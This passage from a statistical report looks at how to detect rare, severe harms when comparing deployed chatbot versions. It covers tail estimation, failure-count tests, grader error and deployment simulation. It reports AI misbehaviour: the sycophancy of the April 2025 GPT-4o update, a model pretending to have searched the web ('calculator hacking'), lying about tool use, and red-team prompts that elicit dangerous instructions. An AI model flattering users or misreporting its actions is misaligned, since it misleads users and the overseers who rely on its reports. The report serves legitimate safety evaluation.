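Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with index α = 1/ξ, ξ = 0 gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a maximum value. Extreme value theory justifies using this form because the tails of most standard distributions approach it as the threshold rises.

If ξ is below 1, the average excess over the threshold is σ/(1 − ξ), and the mean becomes

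E[X] ≈ E[min(X, t)] + P(X > t) · σ/(1 − ξ)

The first part is the capped mean, which the data determine well. The second part replaces the noisy average above the cap with an estimate from the fitted curve.

For power laws, the usual way to estimate ξ is the Hill estimator. If X follows a power law above t, then the logarithm of X/t exceeds s with probability e^(−αs). This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so the average of these logarithms estimates ξ:

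ξ̂ = (1/k) Σ log(x(n−i) / x(n−k)), with i running from 0 to k − 1

The estimate of ξ has a standard error of about ξ/√k, where k is the number of cases above the threshold. This is small enough for the estimate to be useful, but small errors in ξ can change the estimated mean a lot. Suppose α is 1.5 and the developer has 100 cases above the threshold. A typical 95% interval for ξ runs from 0.54 to 0.80, so the factor 1/(1 − ξ) could be between 2.2 and 4.9. The developer still gets a finite range for the mean, although the variance of the losses is infinite. If the interval for ξ reached 1, the mean could be infinite too.

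The analyst also has to choose k. Including too many cases brings in moderate ones that don't follow the tail's power law, and including too few makes the estimate noisy. A common method is to plot the estimate against k and choose a value from the first stretch where the estimate is stable. The plot for version A's three-valued scores has no such stretch.

### Tests that treat the largest observations separately

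Müller applies the same model to far fewer observations. The method sets aside the eight largest and eight smallest values and models them as draws from generalised Pareto tails with unknown parameters. It treats the average of the remaining values as normally distributed, which is reasonable once the extremes are removed.

Removing the largest values also lowers the expected average of the rest, by an amount that depends on the shape of the tail. The test accounts for this shift using the same parameters that describe the eight extremes. Müller then searched numerically for a test that has good power and keeps its false-alarm rate at the chosen level across a broad range of parameter values. The search took a lot of computation, but the finished test is quick to apply.

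In Müller's simulations, the test controlled false alarms much better than existing methods in moderately large samples, including when comparing two means. Its confidence intervals were only slightly longer for thin-tailed data. Müller also proves that, for tail indices between 2 and roughly 3, the error in the test's false-alarm rate shrinks faster than the ordinary t-test's as the sample grows.

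The bootstrap doesn't bring the same improvement there. The ordinary test goes wrong mainly because rare samples contain an exceptionally large value. Most samples don't contain one, and resampling them can't produce it.

The default version of the test needs at least 50 independent observations, but data with many zeros need more. Müller gives the example of 5,000 observations of which 99% are zero, so only about 50 give any information about the tail. At a harm rate of 2%, a developer would need about 2,500 conversations to have 50 harmful ones. If conversations from the same user are correlated, each user counts as one observation. Users who talk to the chatbot far more than others then create another heavy tail, which the test can handle within limits.

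Müller also explains how this differs from classical robust statistics, where analysts assume that some extreme values don't belong to the population. Here the extreme values are part of what the analyst wants to measure. Severe failures fit this second description better, once people have checked that they are real.

The method requires a finite variance, so it excludes tails with α of 2 or below. It also assumes a smooth tail, but under version A the eight largest scores would all be 1,000.

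Semiparametric methods use the raw data below a threshold and a model above it. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) applies this idea to means. *Semiparametric Exponential Families for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2013) adds a feature that suits staged releases, where the old version has a long record and the new one only a little data. It estimates the new version's mean as

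(1/n) Σ {Xᵢ below t} Xᵢ + (share of Xᵢ above t) × (weighted average of the Yᵢ above t)

where the Xᵢ are the new version's scores and the Yᵢ come from a large background sample, which here would be the old version's record. The weights are exp(η · T(Yᵢ − t)), with T(x) = x/(κ + x). A positive η gives more weight to the worst cases, so the estimate can adjust when the new version's tail looks somewhat more severe.

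This makes the estimate more stable than the sample mean, but only because the method assumes that both samples have the same tail index. T rises from 0 towards 1, so the most extreme background cases get at most e^η times the weight of cases at the threshold. If κ is small compared with these scores, a new failure that scores 1,000,000 affects η hardly more than one that scores 1,000. The method takes all its tail severities from the old version's record, so it would understate the harm from a new version whose failures were worse than any in that record.

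### Quantiles beyond the largest observation

Some questions concern harms too rare for the sample to contain. A developer with a million conversations per version might ask how severe the worst one in 10 million would be under each. *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* distinguishes three situations by np, the expected number of observations beyond the quantile, where p is the share of the population beyond it:

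- At an intermediate level, np keeps growing as the sample grows. The ordinary sample quantile is approximately normal. With a million conversations, the 99.9th percentile has 1,000 beyond it.
- At a moderately extreme level, np stays finite, for example at five. The sample quantile still exists, but it isn't normally distributed and the usual confidence intervals fail.
- At an extreme level, np shrinks to zero. The sample quantile is simply the largest observation, which is usually too low.

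The paper's method handles the last two cases by extrapolating from the first. If τ is the share beyond an intermediate quantile,

Q(1 − p) ≈ Q(1 − τ) · (τ/p)^ξ

The analyst estimates Q(1 − τ) from the data and ξ with a version of the Hill estimator, does this for both groups, and subtracts. The paper weights the observations to adjust for non-random treatment, but in an A/B test random assignment makes this unnecessary. (Jones and colleagues also use extreme value theory to forecast rare failures of language models.)

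With α = 1.5, the one-in-10-million score is 10,000^(2/3), or about 464, times the 99.9th percentile. The relative standard error of the extrapolated quantile is roughly

ξ · log(τ/p) / √k

which is 19% with 1,000 conversations above the 99.9th percentile. To have 80% power, a comparison of two versions would need the new version's quantile to be about 2.2 times the old one's. That is a large difference, but the sample quantile would give almost no information about it. The error grows with the logarithm of the distance, so the method can go well beyond the data, though not arbitrarily far.

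In simulations with 1,000 to 5,000 observations, the method had the lowest mean squared error in almost all settings, and its 90% confidence intervals contained the true effect close to 90% of the time. The simulated outcomes all had power-law tails, so the central assumption held by construction.

The paper's real-data example estimates the effect of college education on the hourly wages of 805 American men at age 30. In a sample that size, fewer than one man is expected above the 99.9th percentile. The estimated effect was positive and grew at higher quantiles, which the researchers consider plausible. However, the extrapolation formula produces a growing gap whenever the college group starts with the higher quantile and has at least as heavy a tail, so the growth beyond the data isn't separate evidence of a growing effect.

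Two papers from 2026 address other weaknesses. *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* addresses a problem that arises when the same amount is added to every outcome. The true difference between two quantiles stays the same, but the extrapolated estimate changes because the Hill estimator uses ratios. The ratio of 100 to 10 is 10, for example, but adding 10 to both numbers reduces it to 5.5. If a developer added a fixed handling cost to every loss, the estimated effect of the new version on extreme losses would therefore change even though the true effect had not. The paper's method subtracts a high quantile from the larger values before taking ratios, and extrapolates from the difference between two quantiles. However, its tail estimate relies on a much smaller set of extreme observations.

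Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes*, estimate effects on extreme outcomes for people with particular characteristics. A developer could use their method to check whether the worst outcomes became more severe for teenagers, for example. Their model lets the level of extreme outcomes differ between groups, but its assumptions make the tail index the same for everyone who gets the same treatment, so it can't represent an AI version that gives one group of users a heavier tail than the rest.

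Their simulations also show a general risk of extrapolation. Ordinary quantile regression, which uses no tail model, had smaller average errors than the extrapolating methods in several settings, especially with limited samples and very extreme quantiles, even though it systematically underestimated the effect at the most extreme level with 1,000 observations. When the analyst extrapolates far, small errors in the tail index become large errors in the estimate, and these can outweigh the bias that extrapolation was meant to remove.

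### When the tail changes beyond the data

Extrapolating from any fitted tail means assuming that the pattern in the observed extremes continues past them. Suppose two versions' losses both have a tail index of α = 2 up to the level that one task in 10 million exceeds, but above that level the new version's index drops to 1.1. The loss that one task in a billion exceeds is then 66 times that level for the new version, while extrapolating with α = 2 gives only 10 times. A test with a million tasks per version would almost certainly miss the change.

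A new kind of failure could do more damage. Suppose the severity scale has no upper limit and the new version behaves exactly like A, except that one conversation in 10 million scores 10 million. Its mean severity is about 1.12, compared with 0.12 for A. In 90% of tests with a million conversations, no such failure occurs. In those tests, the developer would fit the same kind of tail to both versions and find no sign of a difference, and checking how well the curve fits the observed scores wouldn't reveal one.

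This is the mixture from Bahadur and Savage's proof. Tail models have power because they assume such mixtures don't occur, and the developer can't determine from the A/B data whether that assumption is justified. The developer would need other evidence, such as tests designed to provoke failures the old version never had.

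## How many conversations it takes to see a rare severe failure

Counting severe failures requires no assumption about how heavy the tail is. The developer sets the severity threshold in advance, counts the conversations above it under each version, and tests whether chance could explain the difference. The count doesn't measure how far each failure lies above the threshold, so it can't replace the severity models for the tail. However, the developer can calculate beforehand how many conversations the comparison needs.

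Microsoft made a similar choice for its cloud service Azure. Pandey, Dang and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates*, explain that the company long tracked the total time its customers' virtual machines were down, then switched to counting interruptions. Its monitoring detected interruptions more reliably than it measured their length, and many short interruptions had annoyed customers without adding much to the total downtime. Graders probably also find it easier to judge whether a conversation crosses a threshold than to score how bad it is.

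### Comparing two counts

If severe failures are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Let X₀ be the number under the old version, X₁ the number under the new one, and N their total. If both versions have the same failure rate and the same number of conversations, each failure is equally likely to have come from either. Given N, X₁ then behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a fair coin, and the probability of a result at least this bad for the new version is

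p-value = Σ C(N, j) / 2^N, with j running from X₁ to N

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j failures out of N. The underlying failure rate, which nobody knows, drops out of the formula. According to Pandey and colleagues, no other one-sided test of two Poisson rates has more power.

Versions A and B have 300 severe failures between them, 200 of them under B. A fair coin gives 200 or more heads in 300 tosses about four times in a billion. With counts this large, a simpler formula works too:

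z = (X₁ − X₀) / √(X₁ + X₀) = 100 / √300 ≈ 5.8

The difference in mean severity gave a z of 5.7, so counting failures is no less sensitive here. Like a quantile, a count also needs no severity weights. Four failures against two is the same ratio, but the p-value is 0.34.

If the new version gets less than half of the traffic, the coin's probability of heads is that version's share of the conversations. A small share exposes fewer users to possible harm but reduces the test's power. With a million conversations in total, an equal split gives about 50 failures under A and 100 under B, and z is 4.1. If B gets only 10% of the traffic, it has about 20 failures, compared with about 11 if it were as safe as A, and z is 2.9.

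Repeated failures from the same user make the p-value too small. If every affected user had five severe failures, the 100 and 200 failures would come from only 20 and 40 people, and z would fall to 2.6. The simplest fix is to count affected users instead of conversations. Pandey and colleagues tried the test on several kinds of counts that don't follow a Poisson distribution. On one common kind with extra variation, it did about as well as a test designed for such data. They also show that a wrong reference distribution only moves the cut-off for raising an alarm and doesn't change the trade-off between false alarms and missed failures. A developer could therefore compare identical versions and adjust the cut-off until the false-alarm rate is right.

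### Checking while the data arrive

A developer who sees severe failures piling up will want to stop the test early, but the p-value above is valid only if someone looks once. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, give a version that allows any number of looks. With equal traffic and no prior view of how much the versions differ, the developer calculates

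odds = 2^N · X₀! · X₁! / (N + 1)!

after each failure and stops when the result reaches 20. If the versions are equally safe, this ever happens with a probability of at most 5%.

A test that allows looking at the results at any time needs somewhat more data. If every failure comes from the new version, the odds pass 20 at the eighth failure, while a single one-sided test would need only five failures. If the new version has twice as many failures as the old, the odds pass 20 when the new version has 60 failures and the old has 30. For A and B, that takes about 300,000 conversations per version.

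Lindon and Malek's test also works when failure rates change over time. Severe failures might be more common at night or during a crisis in the news, but if this multiplies both versions' rates equally, the probability that the next failure comes from the new version stays the same. Software companies use tests of this kind to stop faulty releases. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) describes a production test, with devices split equally between two versions, in which analysts detected a rise in out-of-memory errors almost at once. A software crash leaves a clear record, but some harms from a chatbot might only become apparent weeks after the conversation.

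### The sample needed to detect a doubling

Suppose the old version fails severely in a share p of conversations and the new one in a share 2p. With n conversations each, the expected difference between the counts is np, and its variance is np + 2np = 3np. For 80% power, the difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

np = 2.80 · √(3np)

Squaring both sides gives np ≈ 23.5, so

n ≈ 23.5 / p

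The developer needs enough conversations to expect about 24 severe failures from the old version and 47 from the new one. If the new rate is R times the old one, the same steps give n ≈ 7.85(R + 1) / ((R − 1)²p).

| Increase in severe failures | Expected failures under the old version | Conversations per version if p is 1 in 10,000 | Conversations per version if p is 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
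| 10% | 1,650 | 16.5 million | 16.5 billion |
| 50% | 79 | 785,000 | 785 million |
| 100% (a doubling) | 24 | 235,000 | 235 million |
| 200% (a tripling) | 8 | 78,500 | 78.5 million |

(The normal approximation is rough in the last row. *Exact group sequential designs for two-arm experiments with Poisson distributed outcome variables* covers designs based on the exact distribution.)

A test with a million conversations per version would therefore easily detect B's doubling of severe failures at 1 in 10,000, but it couldn't detect a 5% rise in them, which would take about 64 million. A 5% rise in the harm rate, like version C's, takes 320,000 conversations per version to detect. If severe failures occur in 1 in 10 million conversations, a million conversations will usually contain none under either version, and no estimator can help.

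### When no severe failure occurs

A test without a single severe failure still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. The probability of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A million conversations without a severe failure are compatible with a rate of up to 3 in a million, and a service with a billion conversations would then have up to 3,000 severe failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, a developer needs 30 million conversations without one.

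*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events no one saw during development can become prominent once enough people use a model. OpenAI simulates deployments before release, but these tests can't reliably detect behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, according to AlgeriaTech News.

If neither version fails in n conversations each, we can't tell which one is safer. Each failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 3/n, so the new version could fail a hundred times as often as the old one.

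### What grader error does to the counts

All these calculations assume that the grader is always right. Suppose instead that it recognises a severe failure with probability r, its sensitivity, and wrongly flags any other conversation with probability f, its false-positive rate. The share of conversations it flags is

flagged share = r·p + f·(1 − p)

Because nearly all conversations contain no severe failure, even a small f produces many false flags. With f at 0.1% and every real failure caught, the grader wrongly flags about 1,000 conversations under each version, so the developer sees about 1,100 flags for one version and 1,200 for the other.

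| Grader | Flagged under A | Flagged under B | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100 | 200 | 5.8 |
| Misses half of the failures | 50 | 100 | 4.1 |
| Misses 80% of the failures | 20 | 40 | 2.6 |
| 0.01% false positives | 200 | 300 | 4.5 |
| 0.1% false positives | 1,100 | 1,200 | 2.1 |
| 1% false positives | 10,100 | 10,200 | 0.7 |

A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations hides the doubling, while one that misses half of the real failures still reveals it. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the developer needs about 1.8 million conversations per version for 80% power, instead of the 235,000 needed with no false positives. For failures that occur once in 10 million conversations, the same false-positive rate raises the requirement from 235 million to about 1.6 trillion.

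Pinterest has the same problem when it measures how often users see images that break its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views involve a violation, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. They therefore tune their model grader mainly to avoid false positives, while keeping its sensitivity above a minimum. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that conversations about psychosis or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in how they are measured can greatly change the reported numbers.

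Missed failures distort the estimate most when the count is close to zero. If a grader catches only a share r of severe failures, the rule of three becomes 3/(rn). *Catching One in Five* (2026), on AI agents that handle transactions, found that one grader recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect and reported none in one dataset. If r were one fifth, a million conversations without a flag would be compatible with 15 severe failures per million.

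### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows r and f, it can solve the equation for p:

p = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model graders. With r = 1 and f = 0.1%, it estimates about 100 failures from the 1,100 flags under version A and about 200 from the 1,200 flags under version B.

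The correction doesn't restore the lost power. When the developer subtracts one corrected rate from the other, f cancels in the numerator, and dividing by r − f scales the difference and its standard error equally, so z stays at 2.1. It can fall further because the developer has to estimate r and f from conversations labelled by people. To know a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of version A's failure rate, people would have to label about 10 million harmless conversations.

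The grader's error rates may differ between versions, because a new version may write in a different style. Estimating the rates once and using them for both versions makes f cancel, but it would miss any such difference. If f were 0.10% for the old version and 0.11% for the new one, the grader would flag about 100 more harmless conversations under the new version, as many as a real doubling of severe failures would add.

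*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same grader error rates for two models can reverse their comparison. Fiedler compared two models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions with known answers and measured the quality of each model grader by J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, where specificity is 1 − f. On biology questions, J was 0.09 and 0.18 for the two graders when they judged one model, but 0.38 and 0.53 when they judged the other. One comparison with shared error rates confidently showed the better model as the worse one.

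Fiedler recommends checking that J is high and similar for both models before trusting a corrected comparison, which is good advice for common outcomes but isn't enough for rare ones. The grader with 0.1% false positives has a J of 0.999, and a false positive rate of 0.11% instead of 0.10% lowers J by only 0.0001. A developer who looked only at J would think the grader almost perfect for both versions.

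### Human review of flagged conversations

Reading the flagged conversations works better than the correction, just as it works better than trimming. The grader flags about 2,300 conversations out of two million, and at ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about ten weeks. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the counts return to 100 and 200, and z returns to 5.8. Even if they wrongly confirm 5% of the false flags, the counts are about 150 and 250, and z is 5.0.

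Pinterest uses human review in a similar way. Because false positives tend to push the measured rate up, Dobi and colleagues treat any sudden increase as suspect. They have the grader label the same items again and send the positives that affect the estimate most to experts. The experts usually find that the false positives are borderline rather than harmless. A developer might want to know about a rise in borderline conversations, but it belongs with the minor harms.

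Failures the grader missed are harder to find, because a random sample of unflagged conversations will hardly ever contain one. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), the researchers tried to measure how many violations their automatic scanner caught, aiming to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They still struggled to find the 100 confirmed violations they wanted, and their estimates of the scanner's sensitivity were very uncertain.

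Pinterest gets a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by sampling risky content more often. A separate model gives each item a risk score, and items with higher scores and more views are more likely to be selected. Pinterest then weights each selected item by the inverse of its chance of selection. The risk score affects only the precision of the estimate, as long as every item has some chance of selection.

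Suppose a developer used such a score to pick out 10,000 of version A's million conversations, and these contained 90 of the 100 severe failures. If reviewers read 5,000 of the high-risk conversations and 5,000 of the others, they would find about 45 failures, each representing two. A simple random sample of 10,000 would contain about one. Reviewers would find a failure in the low-risk group in only about one test in 20, but each conversation they read there represents 198, so a single failure would roughly triple the estimated total. Dobi and colleagues therefore watch for estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted items.

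### Forecasts from the most dangerous prompts

Jones and colleagues have also tried to estimate the probability of rare failures without waiting for them to happen, by using the differences between prompts. Even if 1,000 test prompts produce no failure, some have a higher failure probability p than others, and the pattern among the highest values can indicate how high p would get in a larger set of prompts.

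The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest score among n prompts rises linearly with the logarithm of n. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to larger n. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a failure probability of 10⁻³. The exponent has gone from −4 to −3, a factor of 0.75, and on the fitted line it changes by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For 100,000 prompts, the forecast exponent is about −1.7, which is a failure probability of about 2%.

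Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer from any one of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To save time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer instead of all harmful answers. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. They also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 prompts would produce the harmful answer. When they made these forecasts from 1,000 prompts, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

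Errors of this size are acceptable for deciding whether a failure is likely to occur at all after release, but far too large for detecting whether a new version has doubled the risk. One experiment comes close to a comparison of versions. Two models wrote prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, and the forecasts were used to predict which model would find the more dangerous prompt for a given budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

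The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts after release. Jones and colleagues point out that people who want to misuse a model may adapt their prompts to it, which would break this assumption.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare probability by drawing answers from a second distribution in which the rare event is common. If the model under test gives an answer x with probability p(x) and the second distribution gives it with probability q(x), the estimate from k answers is

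(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q cancels the oversampling. Suppose a model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries, and the second distribution does so every other time. In 500 ordinary tries, a tester would see no harmful answer 95% of the time. In 500 draws from the second distribution, about 250 are harmful, each with an average weight of 0.0002, and the estimate comes out at about 1 in 10,000.

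Angell and colleagues checked the method against 10,000 ordinary samples for each of their 313 harmful requests. The estimates agreed, and the method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The check is weaker for the rarest failures. With ten harmful answers in 10,000, the 95% interval for the true probability runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018, and requests with no harmful answers were left out of the comparison. The agreement therefore supports estimates down to roughly 1 in 10,000, but it is little evidence for the much smaller probabilities the method also produces.

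The estimator's accuracy depends on the second distribution, which must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original model can, or the estimate will be too low. If it produces one kind of harmful answer only very rarely, most samples will miss that kind, and the estimator will give enormous weight to the few answers of that kind that do appear. The estimator then has a heavy tail itself, and a tester may see stable results only by chance. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the second distribution close to the original.

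Importance sampling doesn't correct grader error either. It estimates how often the grader would label the model's answers harmful, so with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a true probability of 1 in 10,000 would be estimated at about 11 in 10,000, however many samples the tester draws. Calculating the weights also requires the probability the model assigns to each answer, and Angell and colleagues' method of building the second distribution requires access to the model's internals. Developers have this access to their own models, but outside testers often don't.

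Repeated sampling also changed which model looked safer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B tied when judged only on their most likely answers. With a few samples per request, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but after 1,000 samples the order reversed. After 10,000, Qwen had answered 64% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Llama had answered 74%.

This doesn't mean that Llama would do more harm in an A/B test. Suppose one model always answers 5 of the 313 requests harmfully and never the others, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering any request harmfully each time it is asked. If users ask each request once, the first model gives 16 times as many harmful answers on average. After 10,000 tries per request, the second model has almost certainly answered all 313 harmfully at least once, while the first has still answered only 5 harmfully. The average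 probability of a harmful answer is the relevant measure for ordinary use, but the number of requests answered harmfully at least once is more relevant when a determined person can ask repeatedly.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the highest failure probability among new prompts. They had 7,725 prompts, made up of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. They estimated the failure probabilities for 30% of the prompts and accurately predicted the maximum for the rest. But they split the prompts at random, so most requests probably appeared in both groups, worded differently. Predicting how a model will respond to new topics should be harder.

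### Reaching the tail in steps

A third method needs only the model's answers. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break one small probability into several larger ones. They try 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the most severe results. From these they generate new prompts by small random changes, accepting only those whose results are at least as severe as the worst 10% before. They repeat this until enough results cross the target threshold. After three such steps, the estimate is

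0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × (share of the last set beyond the threshold)

Each step after the first 1,000 prompts takes 900 more, so three steps bring the total to 3,700. If the prompts within each set were independent, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 would have a relative standard error of about 19%. Ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 prompts for the same precision. The real error is larger, because the new prompts resemble the ones they came from.

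Eshra and colleagues applied this method to ten models with downloadable weights and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked at answers of at least 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and, for the ten downloadable models, also at answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly. These behaviours waste computing power rather than harm users, but a program can score them exactly, which removes the grader problem. For very long answers, they estimated a probability of 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at different settings for how long the models reason. They compared the method with ordinary sampling in four cases, and each time the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They don't claim the method is accurate for probabilities much smaller than those they checked.

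They used prompts that were short strings of tokens generated with the help of a small second model, nothing like what people type, and they say the results don't estimate how often the behaviours occur in use. The choice of second model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude and also affected comparisons between models. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning was 1.2 times as likely as Qwen3.8-27B to produce endless repetition with one choice of second model, and seven times as likely with another.

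To estimate harm this way, a developer would need a severity score that rises gradually towards the severe failures. Eshra and colleagues note that tied scores can bias their estimates, and many harm scores are tied. Under version A, 98% of conversations score zero, so the worst 10% would consist mostly of harmless conversations tied with all the other harmless ones, and the method would fail at its first step. A finer score would fix that, but the search would still have to reach severe failures through milder ones. If a new version fails severely on a few prompts and behaves perfectly on all similar ones, the search will probably miss the severe failures because there are no milder ones to follow.

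## What comparisons of deployed models have shown

Developers have published only a few comparisons of harm between deployed model versions, and the two most detailed come from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company ran an A/B test on an update to GPT-4o, liked the results, released the update, and withdrew it within days. In 2026 it published forecast and observed rates of misbehavior for several versions of GPT-5.

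### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

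OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed. In an A/B test with a small number of users, the company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the new version, and most tests on fixed sets of prompts looked good too. Some of the experts who try out each model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch test tracked sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' reactions, and later wrote that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals".

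The ratings were also a poor measure of this harm because the update had introduced a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The A/B test therefore partly measured what the model had been trained to improve, and we would expect such a measure to go up whether or not users were better off.

Ratings can rise with harm. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that Claude users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the model's advice and regretted it. Users can mark down a harm they recognise, but someone who has just come to believe in a conspiracy may think the model helped them. This is only a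 correlation, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

The GPT-4o case therefore shows that an A/B test can miss a harm it doesn't measure. It provides no evidence about trimming, because OpenAI's account mentions no trimmed or capped averages and a thumbs-up rating has no heavy tail to trim. A larger test would only have estimated more precisely how much users liked the new version. Even the small test might have caught the change if a grader had scored the same conversations for sycophancy, because the change was large enough for OpenAI to recognise after a weekend of use.

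OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch because of qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. That seems right after this episode, although we can't judge how reliable the experts' impressions are from one success. We would also need to know how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's second approach, deployment simulation, measures harm directly before release. The developer takes a sample of real conversations with the old model, cuts each off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next answer. A grader then checks the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model to show how accurate the simulation's forecasts were.

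*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* applies this to about 1.3 million conversations, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and nine cover behaviours such as inventing facts or lying about tool use. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release and revised them afterwards, but before looking at the real rates.

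For nine of the disallowed-content categories, deployment simulation could be compared with an existing OpenAI test built from prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models. Across three changes of release, 13 of the 27 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these (92%), and the difficult prompts did so for 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where that test found no failures under any version and so predicted no change. Without extremism, deployment simulation was right on 9 of 10 changes and the difficult prompts on 7 of 10, a difference too small to separate the two methods. Over all 27 changes, deployment simulation was right on 20 and the difficult prompts on 16.

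A developer could also forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation didn't beat that forecast overall (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The researchers reasonably care most about large changes, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change a lot.

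The overall result is also a weak guide to severe harm because the researchers' method of scoring the forecasts gives more weight to common misbehaviour. Invented facts, which occurred in 322 of every 100,000 answers, affected the comparison more than four times as much as all eleven disallowed-content categories together. The result was fragile too. The researchers had miscopied the previous rate of invented facts, and correcting that one number moved p from 0.20 to 0.66.

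The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The rate under GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so they had predicted a large fall, but the rate roughly tripled. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, and estimate that without those differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

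OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. An error that large would hide version C's 5% rise in minor harms. Version B's doubling of severe failures would probably show up as an increase, but the size of the increase would be very uncertain.

### Failures too rare for the simulation

The researchers also used an automatic audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had defined in advance, and found none. They take this as evidence against any new kind that occurs in more than about 1 in 35,000 cases (0.00286%).

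At this threshold rate, the sample should contain about 20 cases, and the chance of getting fewer than ten is 0.5%. With up to ten new kinds, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. The threshold assumes that the audit detects every new kind with at least ten cases. The only evidence for this is one retrospective result, that the audit would have found calculator hacking in simulated conversations before GPT-5.1 came out. Calculator hacking was fairly common by then, so this is weak evidence that the audit would detect ten cases among 700,000.

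A new kind of failure that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about seven times in a sample of about 700,000 and could easily go unnoticed. Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as a round figure for a large chatbot. At that scale, the same failure would happen about 1,000 times a day.

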